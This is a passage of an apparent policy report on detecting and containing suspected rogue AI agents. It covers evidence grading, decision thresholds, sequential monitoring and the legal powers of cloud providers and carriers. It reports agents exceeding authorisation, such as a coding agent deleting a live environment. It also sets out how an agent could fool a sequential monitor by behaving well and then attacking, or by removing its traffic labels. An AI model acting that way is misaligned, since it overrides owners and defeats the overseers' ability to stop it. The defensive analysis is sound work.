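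A human attacker using AI is the hardest explanation to rule out. Human intruders often buy stolen passwords or share servers with other criminals, so their tools tend to have a history. An AI that carried out the whole attack alone would leave no such trail. A person who types a command and waits for the result also leaves pauses between commands. But a careful intelligence service may leave no trail in criminal markets either, and the pauses disappear if the attacker gives one broad order and leaves the AI to carry it out. Then only a record of that order would distinguish a human attacker from a rogue AI. One of the study's interviewees expects many cases to fall in between, with a person setting a task and the agent choosing methods that nobody asked for.

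Ordinary malware is easier to recognise. The same file often turns up on many victims' machines, and security firms may already know it. If a responder closes the route that a simple worm is using, the worm will usually keep trying it, while an agent is likely to look for another. This test takes little extra work, because the responder would want to close the route anyway. However, it doesn't distinguish an agent from a person, and malware that calls a language model may also look for another route.

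A misconfigured test may leave traces of its owner, such as accounts that belong to an AI developer or tools from a known benchmark. These labels can mislead, as the wrong benchmark name did in July, so a better check is to ask the suspected tester to stop the run and see whether the activity ends. Finding a test establishes that somebody can stop the run, but it does not clear the AI, because the agents in July were part of a test and also did things nobody had authorised.

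An authorised agent may simply be doing its job badly. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. To an outsider this could have looked like sabotage. The agent's owner can check whether it used only the access it was given and whether it stops when told to. Some cases will be harder to judge. The study's interviewees warned that people who come to rely on an agent check its work less and let it make decisions they never meant to hand over. Such an owner might sincerely insist that everything the agent did was authorised.

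The last possibility is planted evidence. A competitor might want a company's model withdrawn, or a hostile state might want two other countries to blame each other. An intruder can write anything on a machine it controls, including false log entries and comments in the style of a chatbot. Also altering a cloud provider's billing records and a carrier's traffic records would be much harder. Investigators should therefore look for records that the suspected forger could not have written. If a published rule specifies the signs that lead to a shutdown, people will also have more reason to fake them.

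### How two strong signs can still leave a small chance

The probability that a suspicion is true depends on the *base rate*, which is how often alerts of that kind turn out to be real cases, and on the *likelihood ratio* of each sign, which is how many times more probable the sign is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds implied by the base rate by each sign's likelihood ratio gives the updated odds that the suspicion is true.

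Here is an example with illustrative numbers. Suppose that one in 10,000 alerts of a certain kind at a cloud provider is a real rogue AI. An engineer looking into one such alert finds two signs. The machine is attacking other networks while constantly calling a language model, which is 50 times more probable if the suspicion is true. The customer's bill for using models has also jumped, which taken by itself is 20 times more probable. If the two signs are independent, then:

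Odds = (1 : 9,999) × 50 × 20 = 1,000 : 9,999, or a probability of about 9%.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 alerts, one is real and has both signs. About 200 of the false alerts have the first sign, and about ten of those also have the second. The engineer therefore sees about 11 alerts with both signs, only one of which is real.

But these two signs are not independent, because a machine that constantly calls a language model will run up a larger bill. Suppose that the second sign has a likelihood ratio of only 2 once the engineer knows about the first. About 100 of the 200 false alerts will then have both signs, and the probability falls to about 1%. Treating the signs as independent therefore makes the suspicion look nine times as probable as it is, based on the same observations.

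The base rate matters just as much. At a base rate of one real alert in 100, the two signs would give a probability of about 91% if they were independent and about 50% if they were not. Base rates are likely to differ greatly between observers. A developer testing agents it has trained to attack computers should expect a larger share of its alerts to be real than a cloud provider watching thousands of ordinary customers, so the two could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same sign.

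Nobody seems to know these base rates. An expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that security teams don't currently record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this doesn't help them stop it. Until they record this, any figure will be partly a guess. Organisations could start by recording how each of their own alerts turned out.

The likelihood ratios depend on the rival explanations. Activity through the night is very probable if a rogue AI is responsible, but also if the cause is malware or a backup script, so its ratio is close to 1. A sign is also weaker evidence if someone has a motive to fake it. Evidence can also lower the probability that an AI is rogue. If the customer says the activity is its own test, and this answer is ten times more probable when the suspicion is false, the probability falls from 9% to about 1%.

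### A grading scale for the first hours

Responders will rarely have time to estimate a ratio for every sign, but they can grade each one consistently. Intelligence services have long graded the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of its information. A scale for suspected rogue AI also needs to grade how independent the evidence is, because observers often see the same event, and how recent it is, because agents can move quickly.

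| Quality | Strong | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A record that the suspect could not alter, from someone with no stake in the answer | A record from an interested party that others can check | An anonymous post, or the agent's own account |
| Directness | Establishes the claim itself | Shows something that usually follows from the claim | Fits a rival explanation equally well |
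| Independence | Comes from a separate system and reflects a different activity | Comes from a separate observer of the same activity | Repeats or derives from another item |
| Freshness | Describes what is happening now | Dates from the same day | Is older, or has no reliable date |

Responders should grade each item of evidence against one specific claim, since the same log can be direct evidence of an attack but weak evidence about who controls the attacker. A weak grade on any quality should limit what the item can support. Adding up the grades isn't safe, because ten posts repeating one rumour aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. Freshness matters partly because cloud providers reassign internet addresses, so an address that an agent used yesterday may belong to someone else today.

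In the case of the night-shift engineer, the provider's own records of the customer's machine probing other networks are strong evidence of harmful activity, because they are direct and current, and the customer can't tamper with them. The request for forty more machines is at best moderate evidence that an agent is trying to spread, since a busy company might make the same request. The outgoing file is about the right size for a model's weights, but so are many backups. The unanswered telephone is weak evidence that nobody is in control, particularly at night. The engineer therefore has a strong case that the machine is attacking someone, but only a weak case that it is a rogue AI.

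When the engineer passes this on, readers may also confuse confidence with probability. Intelligence analysts often attach a confidence level, such as "low" or "high", to a judgement to describe how good the evidence behind it is. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst can also think that something is very likely but have low confidence in that estimate because it rests on a single source.

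The 9% in the example would deserve high confidence if the provider had checked many thousands of past alerts and measured the ratios. If the base rate were instead a guess, anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the same two independent signs would give a probability anywhere between about 1% and 50%. An official who hears only "low confidence" may think the danger is small, when the chance that it is real could be as high as 50%. The engineer should report the range, the reason for it and what would narrow it: "The probability is probably around 9%, but it could be as low as 1% or as high as 50%, because we don't know how often these alerts are real. The customer's record of the agent's instructions would narrow the range most."

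## Calculating the threshold for each measure

How probable the danger must be to justify a measure depends on how much harm the measure would do if the AI were under control, and how much harm would follow from not taking it if the AI were not. The engineer's estimate of a 9% chance that an AI is out of control is plenty of reason to suspend one account, but far too little to disconnect a country.

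Doctors face the same problem when they treat patients before the diagnosis is certain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts two cases. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because the disease is deadly and must be treated quickly. A doctor who finds a suspicious spot on a lung wants to be almost 100% certain before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is toxic. Medical researchers have a formula for such decisions, and it applies to AI containment with little change.

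### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the suspicion is true. C is the harm that the measure does if the suspicion is false. B is the net harm that acting now avoids, compared with waiting for confirmation, if the suspicion is true. Acting now is better on average when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + B)

If C and B are equal, the responder should act when the probability that the AI is rogue is above 50%. If B is nine times C, the threshold falls to 10%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone who does not have the disease. Replacing H with C makes the two formulas identical.

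B has to be measured against waiting because a responder who waits can still act later. Suppose an intruder would do $20 million of damage if nobody ever stopped it, but only $1 million in the six hours that confirmation takes. Acting now saves $1 million, so B is $1 million. If a false alarm costs $2 million, the threshold is 67%. A responder who used the full $20 million would get 9%, and would shut down customers on weak evidence to prevent damage that a later shutdown would also have prevented.

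Faster confirmation therefore raises the threshold. There is little reason to act without an answer that will arrive within the hour, but if it will take a week, as it took Hugging Face to learn whose agents had attacked it, B includes a week of harm. Similarly, a measure that expires early has a smaller C because a false alarm doesn't last as long.

### Three worked cases

The figures below are invented, but they show how widely thresholds can differ. A customer's cloud estate is everything the customer rents from the provider. The last two columns show the threshold if C is ten times larger or ten times smaller.

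| Measure | C | B | Threshold | C ten times larger | C ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one account | $5,000 | $5 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Suspend a customer's whole cloud estate | $2 million | $20 million | 9% | 50% | 1% |
| Disconnect a national network for a day | $1 billion | $3 billion | 25% | 77% | 3% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, so making B ten times smaller has the same effect as making C ten times larger. A tenfold error in the ratio leaves the threshold for suspending the account at 1% or below, so that estimate needs little refinement, but the same error can raise the threshold for the estate from 9% to 50%. The engineer's estimate of 9% is almost exactly at the threshold for suspending the estate. If the two signs behind that estimate overlap and the true figure is 1%, the evidence supports suspending only the account.

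B is usually harder to estimate than C. A provider can work out the cost of a mistaken suspension from contracts and past outages, but B depends on how fast the harm grows, how long confirmation takes and whether the measure works. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extends the medical formula to treatments that sometimes fail. Containment needs the same extension. Suppose the national network's B of $3 billion is $4 billion in prevented damage minus the $1 billion that a day offline costs even when the suspicion is right. If disconnection has only a 50% chance of stopping the AI, B falls to $1 billion and the threshold rises to 50%. If the chance is 25%, B is zero and no amount of evidence justifies the measure.

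The probability also has to cover every threat the measure would stop, and suspending the estate would stop a human intruder as well as a rogue AI. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a rogue AI at 9%, a human intruder at 60% and a harmless explanation at 31%, and that stopping the human would save a net $1 million. The expected gain is 9% of $20 million plus 60% of $1 million, or $2.4 million. The expected loss is 31% of $2 million, or about $0.6 million. Because the expected gain is larger, the engineer should suspend the estate even without knowing whether the attacker is a human or an AI.

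Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula goes wrong if the outcome a treatment should prevent is also part of how doctors define the disease, because the calculation then counts that outcome twice. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI is rogue, that half of rogue AIs spread, and that each one that spreads does $40 million of damage. The expected loss is $2 million. If the official defines a real case as an AI that will spread, p is 5% and the damage per real case is $40 million, which gives the same answer. But multiplying 5% by $20 million, the average damage for all rogue AIs, would count the chance of spreading twice and halve the expected loss to $1 million.

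The threshold can depend more on whose losses are counted than on any of this. If the engineer's employer counts only its own, it might compare $1 million in refunds and lost business with $100,000 of damage to its equipment, which gives a threshold of 91%. But most of the $20 million in the table would fall on strangers whose networks the machine is attacking, and they have no say in the employer's decision. A threshold meant to protect the public has to account for their losses.

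### What waiting buys and what it costs

Waiting for confirmation can prevent a false alarm, but harm may occur in the meantime. For the cloud estate at a probability of 5%, waiting for a certain answer avoids an expected $1.9 million in false-alarm costs and adds an expected $1 million in damage, so the engineer should wait. At 20%, waiting avoids $1.6 million and adds $4 million, so the engineer should act without waiting.

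Evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the engineer is trying to reach the customer and thinks there is a 60% chance of a rogue AI. If the customer claims the activity as an authorised test (a likelihood ratio of 0.1, as before), the probability falls to 13%. That is still above the 9% threshold for suspension, so the engineer should suspend the estate first and keep ringing afterwards.

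Pauker and Kassirer, the physicians who developed the medical formula, set out two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor neither tests nor treats when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, tests and follows the result when it is between the two, and treats without testing when it is above the higher one. For the estate, suppose that an investigation costs $10,000 and that finding a real case prevents $100 million of later damage even after the delay. Investigating is then worthwhile if the probability of a real case is above about 0.01%, and suspending before the investigation finishes is worthwhile above 9%. An alert too weak to justify suspension may therefore still justify waking someone up to investigate.

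The cost of waiting rises quickly if the system is copying itself. Suppose that one rogue agent doubles its copies every two hours, that each extra copy does $10,000 of damage, and that a false alarm costs $2 million:

| Time until confirmation | Copies by then | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 8 | $70,000 | 97% |
| 12 hours | 64 | $630,000 | 76% |
| 24 hours | 4,096 | $41 million | 5% |

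The responder should almost always wait if an answer is due in six hours, but a 5% chance is enough to act if the answer is due in a day. The number of copies could not keep growing at this rate for long if the agent hosted its own model, because 4,096 copies at eight chips each would need more than 32,000 chips.

B can also fall sharply. While a file that may contain a model's weights is leaving the network, cutting the connection could prevent an escape. Once the transfer has finished, cutting the connection prevents much less, so the threshold for doing it rises. If responders gather evidence until they are sure, the measure may no longer have any effect.

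Permanent losses complicate the comparison. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size or likelihood should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Suspending a machine while preserving its disks and memory is such an option, though some service is lost. Deleting the machine is worse because it destroys the customer's work and possibly the records needed for confirmation. But the same argument counts against a power cut that would kill hospital patients, because their deaths could not be undone if the suspicion proved wrong.

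Sunstein (2024) observes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes its costs hard to calculate. The US government's guidance on regulatory analysis, in the version used until 2023, allowed agencies to defer a decision while they gathered data, but noted that delay has costs too. Incident responders are somewhat better placed than most regulators to estimate these costs, because they can count new machines and outgoing connections by the hour.

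### Wald's test for when to stop gathering evidence

Evidence about an incident arrives piece by piece, so responders need a rule for when they have enough. The statistician Abraham Wald devised one for quality control in factories during the Second World War. Under his *sequential probability ratio test*, an inspector updates the result after each item and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way, rather than testing a fixed number of items long after the answer is clear.

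The test starts with a likelihood ratio of 1, and each new observation multiplies it. The responder accepts the suspicion if the running total reaches an upper bound, rejects it if the total falls to a lower bound, and otherwise keeps looking. The bounds depend on the error rates that the responder will tolerate. For 1% false alarms and 10% misses, they are approximately:

Upper bound = (1 − 0.10) / 0.01 = 90

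Lower bound = 0.10 / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.10

The engineer's two overlapping signs multiply the ratio by 50 and then by 2, bringing it to 100, so the test ends and the engineer accepts the suspicion. If the customer had first claimed that the activity was its own test, that claim would have multiplied the ratio by 0.1. The total would then be 10, and the engineer would keep looking.

A 1% false alarm rate means that 1% of harmless cases set off the alarm. At a base rate of one real case in 10,000, the chance that an alarm is real is only about 1%. Someone who thinks the rate means that 99% of alarms are real will shut down many innocent customers.

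To avoid this, responders can set the upper bound from the costs and the base rate, by dividing C/B by the odds that an alert is real. If one alert in 10,000 is real, the bound is about 10 for suspending the account, 1,000 for suspending the estate and 3,300 for disconnecting the national network. *Removable Defects* (2026), which analyses when a system should escalate a decision instead of acting on it, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". It concludes that a system is badly built if its threshold cannot change as the stakes rise.

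A higher threshold requires relatively little extra evidence, because the likelihood ratios of independent signs multiply. If each sign is three times as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false, three signs are enough for the account, seven for the estate and eight for the national network. But eight independent signs may be very hard to find.

An agent that rarely misbehaves could look innocent for a long time, so clearing a suspect can take much longer than accusing one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many trials a developer needs for a clean safety test to be convincing. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay would need at least 915 trials if the harm appears once in 100 trials, and 92,097 if it appears once in 10,000.

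Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's test. The proof assumes that responders know how probable each observation is under both explanations, that observations are independent, and that the process producing them stays the same during the test. It also measures efficiency only by the number of observations, without accounting for how much harm happens between them. When harm is growing, the upper bound should fall with time.

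An opponent that adapts can exploit this test. If every normal action has a ratio of 0.9, an agent that behaves well for 22 observations pushes the total below 0.10, which ends the test in its favour, and can then attack. A more careful agent could mix suspicious and ordinary actions to keep the total between the bounds indefinitely. Someone else could plant suspicious signs on a rival's machine to push the rival's total past the upper bound. In each case, the ratios that responders learned from past incidents no longer fit the current evidence.

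Responders can fix part of this with the cumulative sum chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps the running likelihood ratio from falling below 1, so it takes no more suspicious evidence to trigger an alarm about an agent that has behaved well for a month than about one that appeared this morning. Because the monitor never stops, it will eventually raise a false alarm. A deadline deals with an agent that stays between the bounds, because responders must then decide using the probability they have. Neither the chart nor a deadline helps against planted evidence.

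### When the possible loss is immense

If B is large enough, the threshold formula has the awkward consequence of justifying action on every alert. Suppose an official believes that a rogue AI could do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and that disconnecting a national network for $1 billion would prevent it. The threshold is then one in 100,000. If one alert in 10,000 is real, then under the formula the official should disconnect the network at every alert, before anyone has looked for signs of a rogue AI. Disconnecting it for ten thousand alerts would cost about $10 trillion and prevent an expected $100 trillion of damage.

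Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, and give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. It may be timid, and allow someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may deny that if prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. In his *Summary* of the paper, Francis illustrates timidity with staying at home without toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and recklessness with borrowing £20,000 from a loan shark because your lottery ticket might win.

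The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people can stop using the theory when the values become huge. That is reasonable, but an official who does so still needs another way to decide.

The precautionary principle is the usual alternative to calculating a threshold. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) accepts weak versions of the principle, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration's statement that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. He rejects strong versions as incoherent because a principle that forbids any step that creates a risk of harm also forbids precautions, which carry risks of their own. A strong version would therefore require an official to cut off a suspected rogue AI and also forbid the official from doing so.

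In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) nevertheless defends a narrower rule for disasters, which calls for precautions against worst cases. He gives three reasons: people often fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a version of this rule to AI and concludes that it would justify regulation without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. Unlike regulation, which can be cheap and gradual, cutting off a country is expensive and abrupt.

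The related *maximin* rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein's article *Maximin* concludes that the rule is generally a poor one for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being, though it is attractive under some conditions. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein considers it most sensible when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are fairly similar, and the losses from following the rule are not too great. Suspending one account on suspicion of a catastrophic AI easily meets these conditions, but disconnecting a country does not, because the losses are certain and large.

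Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, rejects Sunstein's view that officials sometimes face dangers with no usable probability. Phillips-Robins argues that someone waiting at a crossing can refuse to name the odds of an accident but still has to cross or stay, and either choice implies a judgement about the odds. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but that this doesn't make those probabilities well founded. The legal scholar Daniel Farber also thinks the likelihood of runaway AI is often difficult or impossible to quantify, and that leaving the risk out of an analysis could badly distort it. Having to choose doesn't give an official a reliable probability, though Phillips-Robins is right that waiting is also a choice.

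*In Harm's Way* (2005), a review in the magazine America, argues that Sunstein cannot consistently support both nuclear power and a principle against catastrophe if nuclear accidents could be catastrophic. The principle does have a gap here, because it needs a test for which dangers count. Another objection comes from the debate about AI sentience. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) observes that a precautionary threshold gives no reliable guidance if nobody can confidently say which side of it a case is on. The engineer's range of 1% to 50% has this problem because it includes values on both sides of the 9% threshold.

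Sunstein recommends *breakeven analysis* for cases where officials know a range but not the probabilities within it. If a measure is worthwhile even at the bottom of the range, they should take it. The engineer can suspend the account, because its threshold of 0.1% is below the whole range. A measure with a threshold of 60% would be ruled out. The thresholds for the estate and the national network fall inside the range, so breakeven analysis cannot settle either case. The engineer would do best to take the narrower measure and look for the fact that would shrink the range most.

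The most useful reply to the claim that a tiny chance of immense loss justifies anything is to put realistic bounds on B. Very few rogue AIs would cause a $100 trillion disaster, and cutting off one network might not prevent it. If one in a million real cases would lead to such a disaster, and the measure had a 50% chance of preventing it, the disaster would add only $50 million to B. If B included nothing else, the threshold would be 95%. But if the figure were one in 1,000, the disaster would add $50 billion and the threshold would be about 2%. An official can also cap the loss used in the calculation, which would be timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, though perhaps better than a rule that requires a shutdown at every alert.

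The measure may also carry a small chance of catastrophe. For example, another government might mistake a sudden national disconnection for the start of a war. A one-in-100,000 chance of a resulting $100 trillion disaster would add $1 billion to C and raise the threshold in the worked example from 25% to 40%. An analyst who considers the worst case of not acting but ignores the worst case of acting can justify almost any measure.

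The remaining reply is to require a minimum of evidence, whatever the stakes. Otherwise, anyone who could write a sufficiently frightening message could get a network shut down. Sunstein reports that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applies maximin only to "credible threats". He finds this puzzling, because anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability. Phillips-Robins also argues that agencies should not ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary level. An evidence requirement can avoid both problems if it specifies a kind of record rather than a minimum probability. For example, officials might refuse to disconnect anything without at least one current record of harmful activity that the suspect could not have altered.

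### Fixed rules or calculation on the night

An engineer will not estimate C and B well at three in the morning while a machine is attacking strangers. An organisation can estimate them in advance and give the engineer a short rule, such as suspending a customer's estate if two named records show an attack and nobody reaches the customer within 20 minutes. The engineer then only has to check those facts, because people who had weeks to weigh the losses have already done so. Anyone reviewing the decision can check the same facts.

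Fixed rules also make the decision depend less on how people feel at the time. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* describes mathematically how doctors combine calculation with intuition. In the model, a doctor who relies entirely on intuition always treats instead of testing, while one who feels strongly about a treatment's harms can demand more certainty than the calculation supports. The model isn't based on observations of emergencies, but it suggests that pressure could produce both false alarms and misses. The on-call staff at OpenAI who let the test continue on 27 June had no rule requiring them to stop it, as far as the published accounts show, but a rule based on the activity alone would have stopped it.

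A fixed rule works well only for cases similar to the typical one it was based on. If a false alarm would cost a hospital $50 million, the threshold for suspending its systems is 71%, while for a hobbyist who would lose $2,000 it is 0.01%. A single threshold of 9% would be badly wrong for both. Separate rules for different customers would help, but the people who write them cannot foresee every case. Opponents can also study a published rule and stay just within its limits. Sunstein concedes that in the hardest cases no simple rule is defensible and someone has to use judgement.

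Fixed rules are therefore easiest to justify for measures like suspending an account, where a tenfold error in the estimated losses rarely changes the decision and providers can learn from thousands of past alerts. For a customer's estate, a rule could set the default and let the engineer depart from it by recording a reason, such as that the customer runs an ambulance service. A national disconnection has almost no past cases to learn from, and a tenfold error in C alone can move its threshold from 25% to as low as 3% or as high as 77%. Officials can still agree in advance which records they must see and whose losses they must count, but they will have to estimate those losses when the incident happens.

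## When cloud providers and carriers may act on suspicion

An evidence threshold only helps someone who has permission to act on it. Cloud providers get that permission mostly from their contracts with customers, which let them act on little evidence. Carriers also have to follow telecommunications law, which in Europe allows them to block traffic when they see signs of an attack. None of these rules requires anyone to show that an AI is out of control.

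### From a revoked key to a withdrawn route

A cloud provider can act quite narrowly. It can revoke the key an agent logs in with, cut one machine off from the network while leaving it running, or freeze the machine to preserve its memory for investigators. These steps can fail, since revoking a key may not end sessions the agent has already opened, and the agent may hold other keys. Amazon Web Services (AWS) already takes an even narrower step when a customer's key turns up in public, blocking some risky actions, such as starting new machines, while leaving the rest of the account working.

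Suspending a whole project (a group of machines and storage that a customer manages together) does much more damage. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, this shuts down everything running in the project and locks out its users. Suspending one person's account also suspends any project that only they own.

A model developer can cut off an agent's access to the model wherever the agent's own code is running. This stops the agent from generating new steps, unless it can reach another model, but it doesn't undo actions the agent has already started. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of a payment instruction, which another system may carry out after the agent has stopped.

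Carriers have blunter tools than cloud providers. They can drop all traffic to or from an internet address, but many customers may share that address. They can block the addresses where a company serves its models, which cuts off every user on their network from those models. They can also withdraw a route, which means they stop advertising to other networks that they can deliver traffic to a range of addresses. Networks generally ignore routes for ranges smaller than 256 addresses in IPv4, the older addressing system, so a carrier can hardly use this measure against a single machine.

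### Emergency controls for those who run agents

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026 for organisations that build or operate agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The NCSC wants these organisations to be able to "pull the plug" at once when someone detects or reports an incident, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. As Gulf News describes the advice, emergency controls may need to restrict network access and disconnect the agent from the machines that run its model, as well as stop the agent's own process.

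The press accounts of this advice mention no required level of evidence. That matters less when an organisation is stopping its own agent, because a false alarm does little harm. The mention of reported incidents suggests that a credible complaint from outside may be enough. OpenAI has gone further by requiring evidence to keep an agent running after its most severe alerts. According to Gulf News, its staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

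The NCSC also asks operators to make it easy for others to see where an agent's traffic comes from. Hugging Face could have called OpenAI days earlier if the agents' traffic had carried a label showing its source. An escaped agent may remove its label or copy someone else's, so labels will probably be more useful for clearing legitimate agents of suspicion than for catching rogue ones.

Many organisations could not follow this advice today. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% of whom lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in the result, but even a much lower figure would mean that outsiders often have to stop an agent.

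### What a provider must believe before suspending a customer

If the night-shift engineer worked for AWS, the customer agreement would probably already allow the company to suspend the customer. AWS (2026) may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it "reasonably determine[s]" that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to any third party. AWS only has to determine that there is a risk, so it doesn't have to be confident that an attack is under way. An engineer who puts the chance of a human intruder at 60% and of a rogue AI at 9% could easily reach that conclusion. The 9% might be enough by itself, though the agreement doesn't specify a probability and a court might require a higher one.

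AWS doesn't have to find out who is in control either. Under the agreement, customers are responsible for almost everything that happens in their accounts, whether or not they authorised it. A customer is therefore as responsible for an attack by an escaped agent as for a deliberate attack by an employee.

Google Cloud normally acts more slowly. When a customer breaks its acceptable use policy, Google asks the customer to fix the problem and may suspend the service if the customer hasn't done so within 24 hours. It may suspend immediately if it "reasonably believes" that this is needed to protect its services, its infrastructure or its other customers, or if it suspects that an outsider has broken into the account. An attack on a hospital that doesn't use Google Cloud may fit neither description. However, Google may also suspend a customer immediately for breaching any of a list of restrictions,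 which includes a ban on breaking the acceptable use policy, so it seems able to skip the 24-hour wait in most cases. This power requires an actual breach, so a reasonable but mistaken belief may not protect Google.

An early 2025 version of Microsoft's terms for online services promises reasonable notice before a suspension unless Microsoft "believes an immediate suspension is required". The terms do not explicitly require this belief to be reasonable, but Microsoft does promise to suspend "only to the extent reasonably necessary", which would favour stopping one machine over suspending everything the customer runs. Microsoft's August 2026 list of prohibited uses includes trying to gain unauthorised access to any network.

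These standards seem fairly stable. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to online contracts, lists new billing and termination rules in Google's September revision but no change to the security grounds for suspension. It also records the same suspension wording in AWS's August version.

Model developers have similar terms. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms let it suspend access if it reasonably believed that its services were at risk or that a customer was breaking its usage rules, and required it to make reasonable efforts to give notice. OpenAI's business terms from the same period also allowed suspension for credible risks of harm to third parties.

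Providers differ more in how far they may investigate. AWS promises not to access customers' content except as necessary to run its services or comply with the law. Google Cloud reserves the right to review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible violation, and may log prompts sent to its generative AI services if its tools detect potential abuse. An AWS engineer may therefore find it easier to suspend a machine than to read a file that would show whether the suspicion is true. AWS's limit on access protects customers' privacy but makes false alarms more likely.

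Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes a group of automated attack programs that began as legitimate security-testing tools. The firm Infrawatch found them on 8,105 machines. A provider that recognises such a tool still doesn't know whether it is being run by a criminal, a paid tester or an agent that has left its task, so investigators could use more information.

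If a provider wrongly suspends a customer, the customer bears nearly all of the loss. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and unavailable services, and during a suspension it gives no service credits and can keep charging fees. Google excludes liability for lost revenue and profits. Both cap most remaining damages at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that pays $300,000 a year and loses $2 million in sales would probably recover very little, because lost sales are excluded before the cap applies.

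### A short suspension and a long outage

Google made a mistake of this kind on 19 May 2026, when an automated action suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. In Railway's own *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) say that the action affected many customers and that Google contacted none of them beforehand. Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC, and Google restored access to the account at 22:29.

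The outage lasted about eight hours. Railway's disks were not all ready until 23:54, and its network did not carry traffic again until 01:38. The failure spread to machines that Railway ran outside Google, because they relied on a system hosted at Google to direct traffic. InfoQ (2026) reports that users could not retrieve their database backups during the outage. Railway accepts responsibility for a design that allowed one supplier's action to take everything down.

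C, the harm of a false alarm, should therefore include losses until the customer recovers. Suppose an outage costs a customer $250,000 an hour, and acting now would save $1 million if the suspicion were true. If the provider counts only the 20-minute suspension, C is about $83,000 and the threshold is 8%. If it counts the full eight hours until the customer recovers, C is $2 million and the threshold is 67%. A provider that assumes it can reverse a mistake will therefore suspend customers on far too little evidence.

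A suspended customer also needs to be able to reach someone at the provider. According to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details*, Railway complained that Google took nearly an hour to engage, although Google had restored access to the account by then. Trotter, in *Google intrusion detection problems*, describes an appeal form that seemed to lead back to itself. He argues that an attacker could take down a company by breaking into one of its servers and sending obvious hacking attempts from it, since the provider would then suspend the company automatically. Trotter's account is one customer's complaint, but the attack he describes is plausible wherever outgoing traffic alone triggers a broad suspension and nobody reads the appeals.

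A provider could automate the narrowest steps and leave the rest to a person. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, proposes something similar for defensive AI. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that his framework ranks actions by risk and automates the safest, which often means advising a human. Chismon warns that more research is needed to prove that "low risk" actions are low risk. For example, an organisation that wants to block traffic safely would have to show that it knows every route its clients use.

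### What carriers may block

Under Article 3(3) of the European Union's 2015 Open Internet Regulation, internet providers may not block or slow down particular content, applications or services. Point (b) makes an exception for measures necessary to preserve the integrity and security of the network, of services provided over it, or of users' equipment, but only for as long as necessary.

BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, explains the exception in its guidelines. A provider may block an address that is the source of an attack, behaves suspiciously (for example by faking its origin), or clearly seems to belong to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely. It may monitor for threats continuously, but should start blocking only when it detects a concrete one. BEREC also warns that providers could use the broad concept of security to get around the regulation,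 and tells national regulators to ask for a justification where necessary.

A carrier can therefore act on the first claim in "confirmed", that harmful activity is under way, without knowing whether an AI is involved. The third claim, that nobody controls the agent, gives the carrier no separate reason to block anything. Suppose an agent has escaped its developer and is quietly paying for its own computing power. That might be very dangerous, but point (b) gives a carrier little basis for stopping the agent until it threatens a network, a service or somebody's equipment.

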